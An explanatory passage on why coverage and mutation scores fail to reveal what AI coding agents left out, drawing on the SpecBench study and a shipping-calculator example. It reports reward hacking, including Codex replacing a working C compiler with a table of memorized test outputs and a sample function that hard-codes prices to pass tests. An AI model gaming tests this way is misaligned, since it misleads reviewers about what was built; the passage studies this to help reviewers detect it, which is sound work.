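The strong correlations apply to averages over many suites written from correct code. A reviewer normally has one suite from one agent, for code that may be wrong, so the overall score is a poor guide to whether that suite would have caught a bug. No good evidence supports a threshold, such as 80%, above which a reviewer can stop looking.

A very low score is more useful than a high one. If the tests run only 20% of the new lines, the reviewer knows that the other 80% are untested. Inozemtseva and Holmes similarly say that low coverage may indicate an inadequate test suite, but high coverage doesn't indicate an effective one.

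A reviewer can act on an individual finding, such as a line that never ran or a surviving mutant, without knowing how well the scores correlate with finding real bugs or how often such gaps lead to bugs.

The study's exact figures can't be assumed to hold for today's coding agents. The models date from 2025, and each received one prompt per method, with no chance to run its tests and revise them. An agent usually works in a loop and has the user's request, which could help it notice that the code is wrong. But it could also use the program's output as the expected value, repeating the `StringUtils` mistake. We can't tell from the study which effect is stronger.

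Zhao and colleagues also left out bugs that were fixed by adding a missing method, because they included only methods that existed in both the faulty and the corrected version. Their results probably apply more to wrong behaviour in existing code than to the omissions that concern a reviewer, such as features that an agent never wrote.

One way to get better evidence is to have someone other than the original agent write tests from the request. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, tried this on three small services with 46 deliberately inserted faults. A separate agent session wrote tests from the specification before seeing the code, then added more after reading it. These tests detected more of the faults than the original agent's tests did (p = 0.006). Using another company's model for the separate session didn't increase detection further.

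The original programs in that study were correct, so the study shows that a fresh session can write stronger tests but doesn't show that it will find an agent's real mistakes. The fresh session also occasionally wrote tests that required behaviour not in the specification.

For the shipping calculator, the reviewer could give a new session the five rules and the first line of each function, but not the rest of the code. The session could not write a test of free shipping, because `shipping_cost` takes no order value, and that alone would point to the missing rule.

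## Missing features, stubs and wrong behaviour that both tools pass

The repaired shipping tests run every line and branch of the agent's code and kill ten of the eleven mutants. The eleventh behaves the same as the original code, so no test can kill it. Yet the code follows only three of the shop's five rules. It still charges for shipping on an order of 150 euros, and the address check still accepts every address.

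Coverage and mutation testing both start from the code that exists. Neither takes the request as input, so work that the agent left out can't lower the scores.

### How hollow code gets full marks

With the repaired tests, the scores for each part of the request are:

| Part of the request | Lines run | Mutants killed | Does it work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices and refused weights | 8 of 8 | 9 of 10 | Yes |
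| Address check | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | No, it is a stub |
| Free shipping | 0 of 0 | 0 of 0 | No, it is missing |

The working part is the only one with a surviving mutant. The free-shipping rule has no code to run or mutate, so the scores are the same as if the shop had never asked for it.

Leaving out more work could raise the mutation score further, as with the original tests. If the agent had also skipped the charge for extra kilograms and copied the resulting American price of 10 euros into its test, the equivalent mutant would disappear and the score would reach 100%.

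A coverage threshold can also block a change that improves the code. Stack Overflow's *Making your code base better will make your code coverage worse* (2025) gives the example of a 100-line file in which tests run 80 lines. Merging two identical ten-line blocks that the tests already run leaves 90 lines, of which tests run 70, so coverage falls from 80% to 77.8%. Deleting ten untested lines instead would raise it to 89%.

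### An objection older than coding agents

The software tester Brian Marick noted in *Classic Testing Mistakes* (1997) that coverage can't show how well the tests would have exercised necessary code that the programmer left out. *Flaws in coverage measurement* quotes the advice in his 1999 essay, *How to Misuse Code Coverage*, that coverage tools help only "if they're used to enhance thought, not replace it".

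Google Testing Blog's *TotT* (2008), which cites that essay, gives an example of a function that can report success, a recoverable error or a fatal error. The calling code handles the fatal error and treats everything else as success. Two tests, one for success and one for the fatal error, give 100% coverage. A test for the recoverable error would expose the bug but add no coverage.

Mutation testing would probably also give this code a full score, because reversing the condition or removing the fatal-error code would make one of the two tests fail. A reviewer who deleted every test that didn't raise a score would delete the only test that finds the bug.

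Marick, Bach and Kaner (2000), in *A Manager's Guide to Evaluating Test Suites*, made the same objection to mutation testing. They doubted that tests that catch small changes in existing code would also catch faults that programmers fix by adding code, and they believed such faults make up a large share of those that escape testing. Their other reason for rejecting mutation testing, that they knew of no commercially useful tools for it, is out of date, but the argument about missing code still holds.

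*Faults of Omission* (Marick, 2000) distinguishes omissions in coding, design and requirements. In the shipping calculator, the address stub is a coding omission because the function exists and only its logic is missing. The missing free shipping is closer to a design omission, since `shipping_cost` has no way to receive the order's value. A requirements omission would be something the shop forgot to specify, such as whether free shipping also applies abroad.

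Coverage can still help a reviewer find missing code indirectly. In *Classic Testing Mistakes*, Marick advises testers who find error handling that hasn't run to think of all the user errors the feature should handle, not just how to reach those lines. They may then discover that other error checks don't exist. *Test Coverage*, an article on Martin Fowler's website, quotes a similar remark by Marick that if part of a test suite has a weakness coverage can detect, it's likely to have others coverage can't detect. But this approach has to start from an uncovered line or surviving mutant, and the repaired shipping tests leave only the equivalent mutant.

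### SpecBench

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth et al., 2026) measures how much passing tests can overstate what an agent has built. Its 30 tasks range from a JSON parser (about 1,500 lines in the researchers' reference version) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000 lines). The agent receives a written specification, starter code made of stubs, and visible tests, most of which check one feature at a time.

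The held-out tests combine the same features. For an SQL database, the visible tests try the commands for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a held-out test may use all three in one query. The specification warns that people will use the features together, and the reference version passes both sets of tests. The measure is:

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

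The researchers made about 2,000 runs with Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, paired with several models. In most settings, the agents passed nearly all the visible tests but far fewer of the held-out ones. For Claude Code, the gap was roughly 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the researchers organized its repeated attempts. One SQL database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. It had separate code for each command, and the grouping code couldn't find columns from a joined table.

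The largest gaps grew with task size. The gap that one run in ten exceeds (the 90th percentile) rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference version. (The paper's abstract gives 28 points and omits that this describes the worst tenth of runs.) The largest gap was 21 points on tasks below 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks above 25,000.

This trend is a rough guide, because length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Some large tasks also have few held-out tests. The SQL database has 11, so each one changes the result by about 9 points. A gap of zero isn't necessarily good, since a program that fails every test also has one.

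### A compiler that memorized its tests

The most extreme example in *SpecBench* is a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a computer. Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its compiler looked up each program in the table and produced code that printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

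Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search program that chose between versions kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues didn't measure coverage or mutation scores, but the likely results follow from how the table works. If the entries are plain data, a C coverage tool won't count them as executable lines. It will count only the code that looks up a program and produces the output, and most of that code runs in every test. If the entries are code, such as a long list of cases, each case runs when its test runs.

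The tests would also kill most mutants. If a mutant changed a stored output, the test that checks it would fail, and if it changed a stored program's identifier, the lookup would fail. The main exception would be mutants in the code that handles programs missing from the table, because the visible tests might never run that code.

The same trick works on the shipping calculator. This version of `shipping_cost` passes all the repaired pricing tests:

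```python
PRICES = {(1, "FR"): 5, (5, "US"): 22}

def shipping_cost(weight, country):
    if weight == 0:
        raise ValueError("weight must be positive")
    return PRICES[(weight, country)]
```

The program crashes on a 2 kg French parcel, even though the tests run every line and branch. The tests fail, as they should, if a mutant changes either price, either weight in the table or the comparison, or if it removes the error or the returned price. Unlike the real function, this code has no equivalent mutant.

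The genuine compiler would probably have scored lower than the table on coverage and mutation testing, because a compiler has many branches that a few dozen tests never reach. Adding those scores to the search program's criteria might have favoured the table even more.

### Lack of skill or gaming the tests

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues call any positive gap "reward hacking", which means scoring well on a measure without achieving its purpose. But an agent may also fail the combined tests because it can't build the whole system. The researchers argue that the held-out tests add no new requirements and that the reference version passes them. This shows the tests are fair, but not that these agents could have passed them.

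In one experiment that addresses the objection more directly, the researchers added tests of combined features to the visible set and kept the held-out tests the same. On the SQL database, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agent could do the work but had lacked a reason to. On the C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it hardly changed. The researchers accept that some of these combinations are probably just difficult to build.

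Other results fit either explanation. Weaker models had larger gaps than stronger ones despite similar visible scores. The researchers interpret this as more reward hacking, but lower skill would produce the same pattern. They inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. They don't consider the SQL database with separate code for each command a deliberate exploit.

The gap is therefore good evidence that visible tests overstate how much of the work is finished, but weak evidence of the agent's intent. A reviewer needs to know the cause mainly to decide what to do next. An agent that had no reason to combine the features may fix the program once it sees a failing example. If the task was too hard, the reviewer may need to split it into smaller parts or use another model.

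### Checks that start from the request

Finding omissions requires information from outside the code, and most of it has to come from the request. The table shows how five checks would work on the two omissions in the shipping calculator and on the version with memorized prices:

| Check | Missing free-shipping rule | Address stub | Memorized prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for functions with few mutants | No | A hint | A hint |
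| Trace each requirement to code and a test | Found | Found by reading the line | Found by reading the code |
| Write expected results from the request | Found | Found if one result is a refusal | Found with any new parcel |
| Test what the code must refuse | No | Found | Found with a weight of −1 |
| Keep some tests hidden from the agent | Found if one has a large order | Found if one is a refusal | Found with any new parcel |

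Looking for functions with few mutants takes almost no extra work, because the mutation tool has already listed the mutants. The address check has only one, which hints that it may be hollow. The type of mutant can also be a clue. A real compiler has thousands of comparisons and calculations to mutate, while a lookup table used in its place has mostly stored values.

This is only a reason to read the function, since good code can be very short. A correct function that checks addresses might need just one line if another function extracts the postcode. The check also can't reveal the free-shipping rule, which has no function of its own.

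### Tracing each requirement

Marick and colleagues describe a method that needs only a highlighter. The reviewer goes through the user documentation and highlights every sentence that has a test. Each remaining sentence needs a justification, which can be that other things were more important. For an agent's change, the reviewer can do the same with the request and also identify the code that does each job:

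| Rule in the request | Code | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 5 euros up to 2 kg, then 2 euros per kilogram | `cost = 5` and the first surcharge | French and American parcels |
| Double outside France | `cost = cost * 2` | American parcel |
| Refuse weights of zero or less | The `raise` statement | Zero weight |
| Free above 100 euros | None | None |
| Check the address against served postcodes | `return True` | "1 Main St" is accepted |

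The empty row makes the missing rule obvious. The problem in the last row is harder to see because the row names both code and a test, so an agent filling in the table might mark the rule as complete. The reviewer has to check how the line implements the rule. `return True` doesn't use the address, and the code contains no list of postcodes. The agent's test address has no postcode, so a correct check would probably reject it, and the test would fail.

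Sion and April propose a more formal version called a Verification Contract. Before the agent starts, a person approves a list of claims that the finished program must satisfy and the evidence required for each one. For free shipping, it could look like this:

```
Rule 4: Orders above 100 euros ship free.

Claims:
  An order of 150 euros has no shipping charge.
  An order of exactly 100 euros has the normal charge.

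Evidence required: a test of each claim through the checkout

Open question: Does this apply outside France?
```

When the work is done, a report marks each requirement as verified, partially verified, violated or not verified, with no overall score. Free shipping would be marked "violated" even if the tests checked the other rules well. Sion and April argue that the contract grows with the number of requirements, not the amount of code, so a person can still review it when the code is too long to read. However, in their experiment they gave the testing agents the specification directly and didn't produce any contracts or reports, so there is no evidence yet on how well the contracts work.

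Tracing each rule takes a reviewer's time, and someone has to update the list whenever the request changes. Tracing also misses rules that nobody wrote down, and the code for a rule may still give wrong results even if it has a test.

### Writing the expected results first

The reviewer should work out some expected results before reading the code, because it's easy to accept an answer that is already there. Doing this can also show where the request is unclear.

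For example, the shop's rules don't settle the price of a 2.5 kg French parcel. The agent's code charges 6 euros because it adds half of the 2-euro surcharge for the half kilogram. But if the shop charges the full surcharge for any part of a kilogram, the price should be 7 euros. The repaired tests use only whole kilograms, so they don't reveal the difference. If the reviewer had read the code first, 6 euros might have looked like the obvious answer.

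Sion and April's experiment suggests that an agent can help with this. A fresh session given only the specification raised at least one open question in 91.1% of runs. On average, the original agent's tests detected 85.1% of the deliberately inserted faults, while tests written from the specification alone detected 90.6%. The share rose to 95.4% when the fresh session also had access to the code and could add tests.

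The tests written from the specification detected most of the faults that the combined tests found. With each fault counted separately in each run, both stages detected 186, only the specification tests detected another 27, and only the tests written after reading the code detected the remaining 7. On one of the three services, however, the original agent's tests detected as many faults as the fresh session's.

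Tests from the specification took about 67,000 extra tokens per run, and both stages together took about 126,000. Requiring every test from both stages to pass would also have blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 runs, mostly because the researchers' software couldn't run some of the tests. After they corrected for that, the figure was still 8 of 15. Someone therefore has to compare each failing test with the request before asking the agent to change the code.

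Tests written from the request also can't settle what the shop meant by "each extra kilogram". Only the shop can.

### Testing what the code must refuse

Any address that the shop doesn't serve exposes the stub, but a function that refused every address would pass that test. It is safer to check a served address as well. If the shop serves postcode 75001 but not 97400, the test could be:

```python
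def test_served_postcodes():
    assert is_deliverable("1 Main St, 75001 Paris") is True
    assert is_deliverable("1 Main St, 97400 Saint-Denis") is False
```

A function that always returns the same value cannot pass both checks. The checks take a few minutes to write, but someone has to know which postcodes the shop serves.

A large suite can also lack such tests. In an appendix, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues examine a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 built under human supervision. The compiler passed a standard suite of more than 900 C programs, all of them valid. On the SpecBench compiler task, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests but 83.3% of the 299 held-out ones.

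Almost all of the difference came from invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected. For example, it accepted a program that passed three numbers to a function with two parameters, and another that defined the same variable twice. It failed about 50 held-out tests in total, and only 61 of the held-out tests used invalid programs, so it must have failed most of those 61. It passed over 97% of the held-out tests that combined features in valid programs. The compiler was genuine, but its developers had tested it only on programs it should accept.

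The same idea applies to unwanted side effects. Marick gives the example of adding a child to one patient's family record. Most testers would check that the patient now has another child, but few would check that nobody else in the database gained one. In the shop, a test could change the country of one order and check that the price of another order stays the same.

Refusal tests can't detect that a feature such as free shipping is missing, because it has nothing to refuse. An agent that sees the test can also pass it with code that refuses only postcode 97400.

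### Keeping some tests hidden

Held-out tests make this kind of special case much easier to catch, because the agent doesn't know which inputs they use. The reviewer writes them from the request, keeps them outside the project and its history, and runs them only after the agent says it has finished. The request needs to specify how the tests will use the program, for example that they will place an order through the checkout. Otherwise, a test may fail just because the agent chose a different function name.

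As in SpecBench, some hidden tests should combine rules. Suppose the agent adds free shipping by putting these lines at the start of `shipping_cost`:

```python
if order_value > 100:
    return 0
```

A test of free shipping with an ordinary parcel would pass, and so would the test of a zero weight with a small order. But a parcel with zero weight in a 150-euro order would ship for free instead of causing an error, because the code checks for free shipping before it checks the weight. Tests that cover the two checks separately could run every line and kill every ordinary mutant without revealing this fault.

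The number of tests needed depends on how often the program fails. If it handles a share f of realistic orders wrongly, then n randomly chosen orders will reveal the problem with this probability:

chance of finding it = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If the program handles 10% of orders wrongly, 10 tests on random orders have a 65% chance of revealing it, and 30 tests have a 96% chance. If it handles only 1% wrongly, 30 tests have a 26% chance. Orders that the reviewer chooses for their difficult combinations should reveal errors more often than random ones.

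When a hidden test fails, Sion and April recommend giving the agent the input, the result and the rule the program broke, but not the test itself. The agent could still add a special case for that input, so the reviewer should then try a new input of the same kind. This gradually uses up the hidden tests, so someone has to write more.

Showing the agent all the combined tests from the start isn't a reliable alternative, as the C compiler's larger gap showed. But Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues acknowledge that a small gap doesn't prove a program is correct, because their held-out tests cover only some of its possible uses. If the reviewer has forgotten or misunderstood a rule, the hidden tests will also have the same mistake.
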